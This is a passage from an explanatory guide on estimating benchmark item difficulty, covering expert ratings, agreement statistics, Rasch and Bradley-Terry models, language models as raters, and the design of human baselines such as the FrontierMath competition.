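Estimates for the just-qualified candidate look worse. One study found correlations from 0.04 to 0.54, and another found 0.03 to 0.80 for individual judges. This may be because teachers see whole classes and rarely meet a group made up only of borderline students. Subject knowledge alone doesn't seem to be enough to predict difficulty well. On two university exams in machine learning, professors predicted question difficulty less well than a language model, whose own correlations were only 0.05 to 0.35.

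High correlations can also be misleading, because they reflect the order and spacing of the items but not the overall level. In the example above, where the judges were 0.1 too low on every item, the correlation would be 1. In a study published in 1952, judges got the order of the items largely right, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.84, but their estimated success rates differed significantly from the real ones.

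Splitting a benchmark into easy, medium and hard items only requires ranking them correctly by difficulty, and the average of several experts' ratings will often do that. An Angoff pass mark also requires the experts to estimate accurately how hard the items are for candidates. A benchmark builder who wants to rely on one should have some real candidates answer at least a sample of the items, to see whether the experts are too optimistic or too pessimistic.

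### Choosing and briefing the raters

The evidence on how to get better ratings is patchy, but some choices clearly matter. The first is who counts as an expert. When the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers looked at some FrontierMath problems, he said that they weren't really in his area and that he had no idea how to solve them. His reaction is evidence of how hard they are for an outstanding mathematician from another field, but not of how many hours a specialist would need. A rater has to know both the subject and how people at the stated level cope with it. Someone like Chen, who coaches olympiad contestants, has an advantage in this.

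Few projects can find ideal raters for every item. The developers who rated items for OpenAI knew Python but not necessarily the software each item involved, so OpenAI gave them time to study it. They also had to pass a test based on 50 items that OpenAI's own engineers had carefully labelled.

Raters who solve an item before rating it discover its hidden difficulties. This can take hours or days per item, and it produces a result as well as an opinion. A faster option is to have raters solve only a few items, so that they learn how far off their first impressions tend to be.

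Most raters see the solution when they rate an item. This probably makes items look easier than they are, since an idea that took a day to find may take a minute to read. But raters who don't see the solution may miss what makes an item hard and rate it too low. One way to address both problems is to ask for one estimate before showing the solution and another afterwards.

It is best if raters don't see models' results until they have finished rating. If raters know that every model failed an item, they may call it hard for that reason, and a later finding that models do badly on hard items would be circular. In its audit of SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI had engineers form their own view from the task, the tests and the reference solution before they looked at the automated analysis or the models' attempts. The engineers were judging flaws rather than difficulty, but the same order makes sense for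 both.

In one Angoff study that Kolesnikova and colleagues describe, the correlation between judges' estimates and candidates' real performance on a set of items rose from 0.34 to 0.66 after the judges saw how candidates had done on them. Some improvement is expected when judges have seen the results for the items they are rating. The gains are small when they see results for some items and rate others. An early experiment with a few doctoral students found no significant difference. In a larger one by the same researchers, judges who had such information reached correlations of 0.85 to 0.87, against 0.80 to 0.84 for those who didn't.

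Example items at known levels are still worth including, because they take little effort to provide once someone has measured a few. OpenAI gave its raters a real example for each level of clarity, but only general descriptions for the time bands. An example of a fix that took an engineer 40 minutes would have made "a small change" more definite.

Raters should also work alone at first. In an open meeting, people tend to follow the first or most senior speaker, and three ratings that copy each other are worth little more than one. Separate ratings are also what agreement statistics require. OpenAI asked each rater to explain the chosen time band in writing, which helps if the raters later have to sort out a disagreement. (Some researchers avoid levels and times entirely, and ask only which of two items is harder.)

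The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, is a structured way to let experts revise their answers. Each expert first answers privately. A coordinator then sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers and the reasons behind them, and the experts can change their answers. This usually takes two or three rounds.

Suppose four engineers estimate that a software fix will take 20, 30, 40 and 50 minutes, and a fifth estimates 5 hours, explaining that the obvious fix would make older data files unreadable. In a meeting, the fifth engineer might have kept quiet or lost the argument to someone more senior. When the explanation is shared anonymously, the other four can consider it on its merits and raise their estimates. If the fifth engineer had misread the task, nobody would need to know who made the mistake.

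Experts who agree after discussion can still be wrong. The correlation of 0.34 in the Angoff study was measured after the judges had discussed the items, and the candidates' results then raised it to 0.66. Keeping the first-round ratings as well as the final ones is sensible, because only the first round shows how far the experts differed before they influenced each other.

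## Comparing and combining the ratings of different experts

Experts who rate the same items separately rarely give identical ratings. Benchmark builders usually take the average, which works well if the disagreement is random. An expert who rates an item 3 out of 5 today might rate it 4 next week, and with enough raters these variations mostly cancel out.

Some disagreements between experts don't cancel out when their ratings are averaged. For example, when rating difficulty, a severe rater scores nearly every item as harder than other raters do. If all the experts rate all the items, this raises every average by about the same amount, and the order of the items stays the same. But if the experts divide the items among themselves, the severe rater's items will look harder than they are.

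Experts also have different specialisms. A topologist might rate a topology problem 2 and a number theory problem 5, while a number theorist does the reverse. Both problems then average 3.5, which doesn't match how hard either expert finds them. The benchmark builder has to decide whose experience of difficulty the rating should describe.

Sometimes an item is ambiguous, and experts who read it differently are in effect rating two different items. Rewriting the item solves this, but adding raters doesn't. If the ratings fall into two clusters, that may mean the item is ambiguous. With only two or three raters, though, you can seldom tell from the ratings alone why they disagree.

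### Measuring agreement

Suppose three raters give four items these difficulty ratings on a five-point scale:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Ben | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 3.5 |
| Cleo | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2.5 |

Ada and Ben put the items in the same order, so the correlation between their ratings is 1, but they never give the same rating. Cleo's average rating is the same as Ada's, and she agrees with Ada on two items but reverses the order of the other two.

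Weighted kappa is a common measure of agreement between two raters. It compares the gaps between their ratings with the gaps that chance would produce:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average squared gap on the same item) / (average squared gap under random pairing)

It is 1 for identical ratings and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Ada and Ben always differ by 1, so their average squared gap is 1. Pairing each of Ada's four ratings with each of Ben's gives 16 gaps, and the squares of these average 3.5. Their kappa is therefore 1 − 1/3.5, or 0.71. For Ada and Cleo it is 1 − 0.5/2.5, or 0.80. By this measure Ada agrees better with Cleo, even though Ben's order is the same as Ada's. (Some researchers use plain gaps instead of squared ones, which gives a different number.)

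The intraclass correlation, or ICC, works for any number of raters. It splits the variance in the ratings into a part due to differences between items, a part due to differences in the raters' overall levels, and a leftover part:

ICC = item variance / (item variance + rater variance + leftover variance)

For Ada, Ben and Cleo, the estimates are 1.44, 0.28 and 0.22, so the ICC is 1.44/1.94, or 0.74. Statisticians call this version ICC(2,1). Another version ignores differences in level between raters, so it leaves out the rater variance and comes to 0.87. Someone who only wants to sort items by difficulty can use the higher figure. The lower figure matters if a 4 is supposed to match the description of level 4.

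These figures describe the reliability of a single rater. If r is the single-rater ICC and the raters' errors are independent, the average of k raters has an ICC of kr/(1 + (k − 1)r). With a single-rater ICC of 0.5, the average of four raters would therefore have an ICC of 2/2.5, or 0.8.

Both statistics rise when the items differ more in difficulty, because the gaps between raters are then small compared with the gaps between items. For example, almost anyone would agree on the ratings for a mix of single-digit sums and research problems. High agreement also doesn't mean the raters are right, since they may all have made the same mistake.

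### Reading a very high figure

*NeuroState-Bench* (Jia, 2026) reports a weighted kappa and an ICC(2,1) of 0.977 for difficulty ratings, which is close to perfect agreement. The benchmark has 144 tasks that test whether AI agents keep track of facts and rules over several turns. In one, a dispatcher may only use couriers with a verified badge and relay approval, and a later note promotes a courier who lacks the approval. A program generated all the tasks in easy, medium and hard versions.

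The figure is based on 104 tasks and 216 ratings, or about two per task. The average gap between annotators was 0.048. Two people would have this gap if they differed by one point on five of the 104 tasks and agreed on the rest.

Two annotators could agree this closely without knowing much about how hard the tasks are, if they saw each task's intended level and turned it into a number. The level is included in each task's text, and Jia's printed examples contain the words "Difficulty band: hard". Jia describes hiding headings from annotators in a separate check, where they sorted tasks by type, but doesn't describe hiding the level when they rated difficulty.

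Hiding the level from annotators might not have been enough, either. The program makes a task harder by adding longer delays, more contradictions and more distracting information, so after reading a few tasks, an annotator could probably tell which of the three levels the next one belonged to. The average ratings for the levels were about 2.2, 3.0 and 4.1 out of 5, as one would expect if annotators recognised the design.

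The tasks may still be in the right order of difficulty for people. The success rates of people who attempted them without seeing the labels would be better evidence for this. The ratings have little effect on the benchmark's scores. By Jia's formula, they make an average hard task count only about 11% more than an average easy one, on top of a weight that the program assigns to each level.

### Correcting for severity

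If Ben always rates items a point higher than Ada, the obvious correction is to subtract a point from Ben's ratings. The many-facet Rasch model does this more carefully. It extends the logistic curve for right and wrong answers to ratings with several levels, and gives each rater a number for severity. For difficulty ratings, it can be written as

ln(chance of rating k / chance of rating k − 1) = item difficulty + rater severity − threshold for k

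The thresholds show how hard an item has to be before raters move up to the next level. The model is more commonly used in marking people's work, as in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026). Severity then has a minus sign, because a severe marker gives lower marks.

If an item has a difficulty of 1 and the threshold for a rating of 4 is also 1, a rater with a severity of 0 is equally likely to choose 3 or 4. For a rater with a severity of 1, the odds of 4 over 3 are e to 1, so the rater chooses 4 about 73% of the time when deciding between the two.

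Software estimates all the difficulties, severities and thresholds together by searching for the values that make the ratings most probable. This requires some overlap between raters. Suppose Ada and Ben split 200 items but both rate 20 of them, and Ben's ratings on the shared items are about a point higher than Ada's. If Ada rates one of her own items 3 and Ben rates one of his 4, the model will place the two items at about the same difficulty. Without shared items, there would be no way to tell whether Ben is severe or got the harder half.

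Test builders can use the model before anyone takes the test. *DRIVE-T* (2025), for example, applies it to raters' scores when selecting items for a test of how well people understand charts.

The correction removes only differences between raters. The model needs a zero point, which is commonly set at the raters' average severity. If the whole panel thinks the items are easier than they are, the corrected ratings will also be too low.

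The basic model also assumes that each rater's severity stays the same, but *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* notes that it can drift over time and needs monitoring. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) questions the related assumptions that a rater is equally severe towards everything they rate and that the order of rating doesn't matter. The topologist who finds only number theory hard violates the first assumption, and a rater who sees an easy item just after a very hard one may violate the second.

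More complex models can allow for some of these effects. *Rating the Raters* (2026) describes a stricter tradition in which researchers don't adjust the model to suit the data, and instead treat a poor fit as information about the items, the raters or the quality being rated. This approach is useful to benchmark builders because an item whose ratings fit badly may be ambiguous.

### When experts answer different questions

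The OECD met this problem when it asked specialists to judge AI rather than test items. It wanted to find out which questions AI could answer in its Survey of Adult Skills, which tests everyday literacy and numeracy. About 250,000 adults had already taken the survey, so the OECD knew how difficult each question was for people.

According to the OECD's *Methodology for assessing AI capabilities using the Survey of Adult Skills (PIAAC)*, a group of computer scientists judged the questions in 2016. In 2021, a group of 11, including six from the 2016 group, rated 57 literacy and 56 numeracy questions. For each question, they chose a figure from 0% ("No, AI cannot do it") to 100% ("Yes, AI can do it") in steps of 25 percentage points, or answered "Don't know". They were asked to imagine a research team with one year and $1 million to adapt existing techniques to the test.

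The experts first rated the questions separately online. Each then received their own ratings next to the group's averages, and they spent four hours discussing the questions they disagreed on most. Afterwards they could change their ratings. This resembles the Delphi method but allows much more open discussion.

In *Experts’ assessments of AI capabilities in literacy and numeracy*, the OECD counted ratings of 75% and 100% as yes and 0% and 25% as no, ignored the experts who answered "Maybe" or "Don't know", and took the majority view. It also tried giving less weight to unsure answers, counting "Maybe" as half a yes, and requiring a two-thirds majority. In literacy, at least two-thirds of the experts agreed on 48 of the 57 questions.

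In numeracy, the experts reached that level on only 18 of the 56 questions, even after the OECD brought in four specialists in mathematical reasoning by AI. When unsure answers counted for less, the number of questions fell to three. Five of the 15 experts gave average ratings between 0% and 20%, and four gave averages between 80% and 100%.

The discussions showed that the two camps understood the task differently. One question shows a salesperson's mileage log and asks for the travel expenses due for the last trip. The optimists thought a team could train a system to handle tables like this one. The pessimists had in mind a single system that could solve every question in the test, including those with maps and graphs, and doubted that anyone could build it.

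A severity correction would make things worse here. It would treat the pessimists as strict raters and the optimists as lenient ones, and move both towards the middle, so the result would answer neither group's question. A majority vote is not much better, because it depends on how many people from each group happened to be on the panel.

Asking about narrow and general systems separately would avoid the problem. The OECD moved toward this by giving the four added specialists more examples and asking them to describe one system for the whole numeracy test. Their combined ratings were still fairly close to those of the original 11. The OECD's *Is Education Losing the Race with Technology?* concluded that AI could outperform 90% of adults in literacy and 57–88% in numeracy. The numeracy figure is less reliable because only a thin majority of experts agreed on many of the questions.

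### Pairwise comparison

Experts can avoid the problem of severity by comparing items instead of rating them. In pairwise comparison, an expert sees two items and decides which is harder, so even a rater who finds everything hard has to choose one.

Comparative judgement goes back to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone in the 1920s. *Comparative judgement in education research* describes its main assumption, which is that people are consistent when they compare things but inconsistent when they judge them one at a time. For example, most people can tell which of two suitcases is heavier but would guess badly at the weight of either.

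The Bradley-Terry model turns the choices into a scale. It gives each item a number for difficulty, and the chance that an expert calls item A harder than item B is

e^A / (e^A + e^B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(A − B))

This is the same logistic curve as before, applied to the gap in difficulty between two items instead of the gap between a test-taker and an item. If 8 of 10 experts call item A harder than item B, the estimated gap is ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39.

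The model can be checked by adding gaps. If 7 of 10 experts call B harder than C, the gap between B and C is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Adding this to the gap between A and B gives a gap of about 2.23 between A and C, so about 9 in 10 experts should call A harder than C. If far fewer do, the experts may be judging different pairs by different standards, such as the amount of knowledge needed for one pair and the length of the calculation for another.

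Ten judgements give only a rough estimate of the gap. The standard error of the 1.39 is about 0.79, so a larger panel could well be evenly split. And if all ten experts choose A, the formula gives an infinite gap. In practice, each item appears in many pairs, and software finds the difficulties that best fit all the choices.

Bradley-Terry values describe how consistently experts see a difference in difficulty between items, not how much that difference affects people who attempt them. Benton (2020), in *How useful is comparative judgement of item difficulty for standard maintaining?*, criticises researchers who use these values as if they were Rasch difficulties. Nearly every expert would say that 17 + 15 is harder than 7 + 5, so the two sums would have very different Bradley-Terry values. But nearly every adult can do both, so both Rasch difficulties would be very low.

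### Whether comparisons are worth the cost

There are n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs among n items, which is 1,770 for 60 items and 4,950 for 100. Experts don't have to judge them all. Ballon and colleagues had a language model compare 1,876 algebra problems and found that 36 comparisons per problem gave nearly the same order as 200. That required 33,768 comparisons, out of about 1.76 million possible pairs.

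At a minute per comparison, this would still take people about 560 hours, while rating each problem once at a minute each would take about 31. Even if three experts separately rated every problem, their combined time would be about a sixth of the time needed for the comparisons. The difference would matter even more for research-level items, which can take much longer than a minute to read.

It is unclear whether the extra work makes the results more accurate. *Estimating Item Difficulty With Comparative Judgments* (Attali, Saldivia and colleagues, 2014) describes earlier results from independent ratings as mostly disappointing and argues that judges do better when they compare items. Judges in that study ranked small sets of items, and Kolesnikova and colleagues give its average correlation with real difficulty as 0.70. Some panels have done better than this with direct estimates.

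Kolesnikova and colleagues found no study in which experts ranked items and estimated success rates independently and researchers scored both methods on the same measure. In the closest study, from 1953, judges first ranked the items and then estimated the share of people who would succeed on each. The pooled rankings correlated with the real order at 0.78 to 0.84, and the pooled estimates correlated with the real success rates at 0.80 to 0.87. These are different kinds of correlation, and ranking the items first may have improved the estimates, but there is no sign of a large advantage for ranking.

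Benton's results are discouraging. Benton compared experts' pairwise judgements about six GCSE papers with the results of over 5,000 candidates per paper. (The GCSE is an exam that pupils in England usually take at 16.) The correlations ranged from 0.26 to 0.57 in size. In most cases, the judgements were about as informative as the results of one randomly chosen pupil, and the results of five pupils were almost certain to be more informative than the judgements.

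Predictions of each item's average mark based on the experts' judgements were typically off by about 20 percentage points, compared with about 22 for guessing that every item was average. But exam papers contain few items that are obviously easy or hard. Benton points out that adding some single-digit sums would have raised the correlations without making the experts any better at judging the other items.

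Benton's comparison suggests trying school exam items on a handful of pupils, if the exam board can keep the items secret. Five specialists might need several days for each item in a benchmark of research problems, so weak evidence that is quick to collect is more attractive there.

### Language models as raters

Language models can make thousands of comparisons at little cost. Kolesnikova and colleagues tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-235B on mathematics items from a Dutch learning website for primary schools. They chose 60 items in each of six areas, such as subtraction and word problems, and knew the items' real difficulty from thousands of pupils' answers. The models either estimated the share of pupils who would get an item right or judged which of two items was harder.

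| Method | Average rank correlation with real difficulty |
|---|---|
| Direct estimate, model's single answer | 0.49 |
| Direct estimate, with two example items | 0.58 |
| Direct estimate, with token probabilities | 0.63 |
| Direct estimate, with both | 0.67 |
| Pairwise comparison, all versions | 0.71–0.73 |

Token probabilities are the probabilities a model assigns to each possible next piece of text. A model that answers 0.6 may have given 0.5 and 0.7 nearly as much probability, so averaging over the options gives a finer estimate than the single answer. This averaging closed much of the gap with pairwise comparison. When the two example items were also included, the remaining difference for GPT-4o and DeepSeek was small enough to be due to chance.

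A likely reason pairwise comparison did better is that the single answers had only one decimal place, so many items tied. A finer scale would also break these ties. Pairwise comparison also removes differences in severity between raters, but this doesn't help when one model rates everything. The advantage could therefore be larger or smaller for a panel of people than for the models.

Averaged over all the methods, the correlations ranged from 0.77 for subtraction to 0.50 for word problems. Kolesnikova and colleagues looked only at the order of the items, so the results don't show whether the models got the overall level right.

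With GPT-4o, 360 direct estimates cost $0.16 and took about five minutes. The cost table lists $5.32 and nearly two hours for 7,020 comparisons. Covering every pair in the six areas would take 10,620 comparisons, so the full cost was perhaps $8, still far less than the cost of an hour of an expert's time.

Ballon and colleagues tested pairwise comparison on three sets of items, with OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as judges. On two of the sets, the models also rated each item directly from 1 to 10, but the researchers didn't report how well those ratings matched people's labels or results. On the 1,876 algebra problems, the Bradley-Terry scores correlated at 0.80 and 0.82 with what the researchers call "human labels". Some of these labels came from experts' ratings of mathematics competitions. Where no such rating existed, GPT-4o supplied the label, using the experts' ratings of other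 competitions as examples, so part of the agreement is between language models.

The other two sets allowed a comparison with people's actual results. On 787 English reading questions, the correlations were 0.48 for o3 and 0.53 for Gemini. On 34 questions from an Indian entrance exam in mathematics, they were 0.24 and 0.44, but these estimates are very uncertain because there were so few questions. The models matched the labels much better than they matched people's performance, but the labels and the performance data covered different subjects. The instructions may also have contributed to the gap, since they asked which problem was "more difficult" without saying for whom. Kolesnikova and colleagues, by contrast, told their models the pupils' school year and the time limit.

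Unlike those two studies, a 2025 study had people and AI models rate the same items, 20 reading questions from an English test for university applicants that 2,019 people had taken. Four AI tools and two people with experience teaching English rated each question's difficulty from 1 to 5. The rank correlations with real difficulty were 0.66 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.52 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.41 for ChatGPT-5 and 0.19 for DeepSeek R1, compared with 0.52 and 0.29 for the two people. The two people's agreement with each other, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.54, far below the 0.977 for NeuroState-Bench.

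Twenty questions are too few to rank the raters, because a correlation of 0.66 on that many is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.85. It is clearer that the people and the AI tools all tended to judge the questions easier than they were. When the AI tools estimated success rates directly, they were off by 16 to 20 percentage points on average. Combining their ratings with those of the human raters wouldn't have removed this error, because they all tended to err in the same direction.

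Most of these models are more than a year old, and newer ones may do better, but improvement isn't guaranteed. On the same 20 questions, GPT-4o earlier reached a correlation of 0.48, slightly above the 0.43 for ChatGPT-5's estimated success rates. Judging difficulty requires some idea of how weaker candidates go wrong, and getting better at answering the questions may not help with that.

All the items with real results were for schoolchildren, exam candidates or language learners, so these studies are weak evidence about items that challenge specialists. For specialist items, a benchmark builder could have a model roughly sort them by difficulty and ask experts to rate a sample from each part of the list. Using the model's ratings alone would be risky, because a model may rate an item as hard when it is hard only for models.

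## Testing human experts on the same questions

When specialists attempt an item, their success rate measures its difficulty directly, so judges don't have to predict how a typical specialist would do. If 12 out of 20 solve it, the true success rate for such specialists is probably between about 39% and 78%. Testing people also shows how hard the items are overall, which judges often get wrong even when they rank the items well.

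A human baseline can still mislead, because it depends on who took part, what resources they could use and how hard they tried. Most choices in a baseline study favour either the people or the model, often unintentionally.

### Choosing the people

A human baseline describes only the population tested, so researchers have to decide which population matters before recruiting. Microsoft compared generalist physicians with MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system in which several AI "doctors" confer, on 304 very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026) reports that the system diagnosed 83% of the cases correctly, while the physicians diagnosed 22% correctly without reference materials and 36% with textbooks and web search. The article also cites an objection from the news site TechCrunch that hospitals normally give such cases to specialists or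 teams. The study is therefore weak evidence of how the system compares with the doctors who would handle these cases, but generalists may be the right comparison for a clinic with no specialist to call.

Recruiters then must check that participants belong to the chosen population. *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (2026) tests how well AI agents use protein design software. For its human comparison, researchers recruited 11 people with a PhD or at least five years' equivalent experience, which they verified from CVs and publications. Seven also met the preferred qualifications, such as hands-on experience with the main design tools. The other four may have lost time getting used to the software, which would make the tasks look harder than they are for a regular user.

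It also helps to keep the people who wrote the questions out of the baseline. *SciPredict* (2026), which tests predictions of the results of scientific experiments, used a separate group for its baseline and matched each person to questions in their own area. About 74% of this group had doctorates, but about 8% had only a bachelor's degree, so the experts' qualifications varied quite a bit.

### Matching the task

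Whether a model beats people on a question about an image can depend on how the people are shown the image and question. Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *HumanVQA* with 960 image questions from ten benchmarks. They showed people each image either for 80 milliseconds or for as long as they wanted, and gave the question either before or after the image. In the main online study, people answered 66.9% of questions correctly when they saw the image briefly and read the question afterwards, and 81.0% when they read the question first and had unlimited time. Thirteen of 20 AI models beat people in the first condition, but only six did in the second.

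The number of answer options also mattered. On 192 items that originally had more than two, people's accuracy was 16 to 21 points lower with all the options than with only two.

For one of the ten benchmarks, V*, the published human score is 98.95%. In the study by Kang and colleagues, people reached at most 60.6% on a sample of its items, even with only two options, where guessing would give 50%. V* asks about small details in large images, and some of these may have been too small to see at the size shown, in which case the lower score partly reflects the display. Kang and colleagues recommend letting people zoom in on such images or labelling the human score as limited by the display. Their recommended standard condition is to show the question first and set no time limit on viewing, which is closest to how testers present items to models.

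Giving people and AI models exactly the same conditions isn't always possible or fair. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well each group designs machine learning experiments. Everyone described their experiments to the same AI coding agent, which ran them, so their own programming skills had little effect. Both groups had up to 40 hours of computing time on one processor and 120 hours overall. But the study also paid each of the 24 human experts to read about the field for 4 to 16 hours before starting. This helped the people, although a language model has already been trained on much of the relevant literature.

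What a human baseline measures depends on whether participants can use AI. *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* barred AI assistance, and participants installed browser extensions that blocked AI-generated search results. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether an AI system can build other AI agents, let participants use the Claude Code assistant. Two people attempted each task, with a flexible four-hour limit, and the better of the two outperformed the AI system on most tasks. This comparison is useful for a company whose engineers already use AI, but it doesn't show how well people would do without it.

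### Effort, marking and uncertainty

Experts who get bored or tired do worse than they could, so researchers usually pay them, and the form of payment affects how carefully they work. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of biology tasks for AI agents, paid biologists $200 for each task they finished, with a limit of five hours per task. Someone who finished in an hour would earn $200 an hour, while someone who used all the time would earn $40 an hour. Pay per task attracts people who work fast, but it gives them little reason to check their answers. A bonus for correct answers would help.

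It also gives them a reason to ask a chatbot, and part of the human baseline would then measure the chatbot. *ABC-Bench* told participants not to use AI and enforced this by checking screenshots of their work and comparing their submissions with answers from AI models.

Human and model answers should be marked in the same way. If a person marks the human answers and accepts a formula in an unusual form, while a program rejects the same formula from a model, the people will look better than they are. Models sometimes refuse to answer, especially in biology, which also complicates the comparison. Counting refusals as failures measures how useful a model is in practice, while excluding them better reflects what it can do. *ABC-Bench* reports scores corrected for refusals and flags the results of any model that refused at least half the time.

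Baselines from a handful of people are also very uncertain. Suppose 11 experts' scores have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The standard error of their average is then 20/√11, or about 6 points, and a 95% interval extends about 13 points either side. Running the model more times won't narrow that interval. *ABC-Bench* ran each model ten times per task and plots an interval around each model's average, but it plots the human average as a line with no interval, so a reader could easily think the human average is more certain.

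### What published baselines leave out

Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that human baselines need to be more rigorous and better documented. They drew on measurement theory and research on AI evaluation to develop a framework for designing, carrying out and reporting baselines, then turned its recommendations into a checklist and used it to review 115 existing baselines. In their summary for general readers, they conclude that most comparisons between people and AI aren't very trustworthy, partly because many studies test too few people and some effectively give people and AI systems different tasks.

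The human comparison is often missing or hard to interpret. Kang and colleagues reviewed 101 papers that introduced benchmarks of questions about images. Fifty-two had no human baseline, and another 28 gave a human score but not the number of participants. Only one paper mentioned a time limit for participants, and only one gave the screen resolution. As Kang and colleagues point out, some of these studies may have been careful, but readers can't tell which.

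*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations in chemistry and biology, asks developers to state how many people took part in the human baseline, how they were recruited and what qualifications they had. Developers should also report how the people scored, which resources they could use, and any differences between the human test and the AI test. If there is no human baseline, they should explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible. A developer can meet all these requirements with a poorly designed baseline, but the reported details could help readers identify its flaws.

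### The FrontierMath competition

Epoch AI's attempt to find a human baseline for FrontierMath shows that a single study can give many answers. The competition took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, on 30 March 2025. In the announcement, *FrontierMath competition*, the organisers offered every participant $150 and warned that they might have to select among applicants.

About 40 people took part, in eight teams of four or five. Participants had to show exceptional mathematical ability, for example with a PhD or, for undergraduates, a very strong competition record. Most teams had a roughly even mix of undergraduates and subject experts. Each team had 4.5 hours for 23 problems and could search the internet and write code, but couldn't use generative AI or contact anyone outside the team.

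Seven of the problems were "general" problems that a bright undergraduate could understand. The organisers had removed an eighth because its author was competing. The other 16 were "advanced" problems in topology, algebraic geometry, combinatorics and number theory, which Epoch AI had chosen to suit the experts taking part. An advanced problem was worth two points and a general one was worth one, with an extra point for each of the five categories in which a team solved at least one problem. This scoring encouraged teams to try a range of fields, which may have led them to solve slightly fewer problems. The top three teams won $1,000, $800 and $400.

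The teams generally solved between 13% and 26% of the problems. Epoch AI compared the teams with OpenAI's o4-mini, then the best available AI system on the benchmark. The model solved five problems, all of which at least one team had also solved.

| | Share of the 23 problems | Adjusted to the full benchmark's mix of tiers |
|---|---|---|
| Average team | 19% | About 30% |
| o4-mini | 22% | About 37% |
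| Solved by at least one team | About 35% | About 52% |

The model therefore beat the average team but not the eight teams combined. Epoch AI thinks the average is too low, because none of the teams had experts in all four advanced fields. A team without a topologist would probably fail a topology problem that a topologist could solve. But Epoch AI thinks the combined figure is too high, because it gives people up to eight chances at each problem while the model had one. It estimates the human score for the competition at 20–30%.

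The teams' successes were concentrated on the same eight problems, and an average of more than four teams solved each one. Most of the other 15 were probably too hard for any of the teams in the time available. If each team had instead had an independent 19% chance on every problem, at least one team would have solved about 81% of them, since 1 − 0.81⁸ ≈ 0.81, and the gap between the two figures would have been much larger.

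Estimating a human level for the whole benchmark is harder. Tier 3, the hardest tier in the competition, made up 70% of its problems but only 40% of the full benchmark, so Epoch AI reweighted the results by tier and estimated a human level of 30–50%. Epoch AI doubts this adjustment because the same method greatly overestimated o4-mini's score on the full benchmark. The three Tier 2 problems account for 40% of the reweighted score, or about 13 percentage points each, compared with 2.5 for each of the 16 Tier 3 problems.

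The estimate also depends on which problems were chosen. FrontierMath covers most of modern mathematics, but the organisers left analysis out of the advanced problems because few of Boston's mathematicians specialise in it. They wanted to compare reasoning more than knowledge. On the full benchmark, the same teams would face many problems in fields none of them knew well, and would probably score below 30–50%.

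The teams also had little time, which is another reason to treat these figures as a lower limit on what mathematicians can do. With 23 problems in 4.5 hours, a team working together had under 12 minutes for each. If its members split up, they had about an hour of one person's time per problem. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* puts the effort for a typical problem at several hours for a researcher in the right field.

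### Where models stand now

Models have since passed all of these estimates. Epoch AI measured Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 87% on Tiers 1 to 3, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. It scored 88% on Tier 4, which is harder than anything in the competition. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. By 12 September 2026, AI systems had collectively solved every Tier 4 problem, according to the Chinese technology outlet 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026).

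These scores aren't strictly comparable with the teams' results, because the teams attempted the problems before the June 2026 corrections. If some of the 23 competition problems were faulty, the teams may have lost marks for correct answers, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole gap of 35 points or more.

OpenAI also funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to some of the problems and solutions. An earlier result suggests this didn't inflate its models' scores, at least then. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro solved 10 of the 20 problems OpenAI hadn't seen, compared with 5 of the 28 it had.

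A newer set in the FrontierMath series has no human baseline of the usual kind. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, tested five AI systems on 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra scored 3% and the others scored zero. No mathematician who had tried these problems had solved them, so 3% is a better result than it looks by itself, but nobody knows how a good mathematician would score with a similar budget.

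### Individuals, teams and panels

Epoch AI tested teams in the FrontierMath competition and then pooled their answers. It could also have tested people individually, or given each problem only to specialists in its field. These methods can produce very different results.

Say a test has equal numbers of questions in virology, genetics and immunology. Three specialists, one from each field, each solve 60% of the questions in their own field and 15% in each of the other two. Each scores 30% on the whole test, the average of 60, 15 and 15. If each specialist answers only the questions in their own field, the panel scores 60%. If a question counts as solved when at least one specialist gets it right, and their successes are independent, the panel scores 1 − 0.4 × 0.85 × 0.85, or about 71%.

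| Baseline | Score in the example | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | 30% | Would the model do better than one specialist who has to answer everything? |
| Team | Perhaps about 60% | Would it do better than a group who can divide the work and discuss it? |
| Matched specialists | 60% | How does it compare with the right person for each question? |
| Best of many attempts | 71% | Which questions can people like these solve at all? |

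The team's score is uncertain because it depends on how well the members work together. They might talk the virologist out of a correct answer, or combine partial ideas to answer a question that none of them could answer alone. A model that scores 50% on this test does better than any of the three specialists but worse than the panel, so headlines could call it "superhuman" or "below expert level" with some basis for either.

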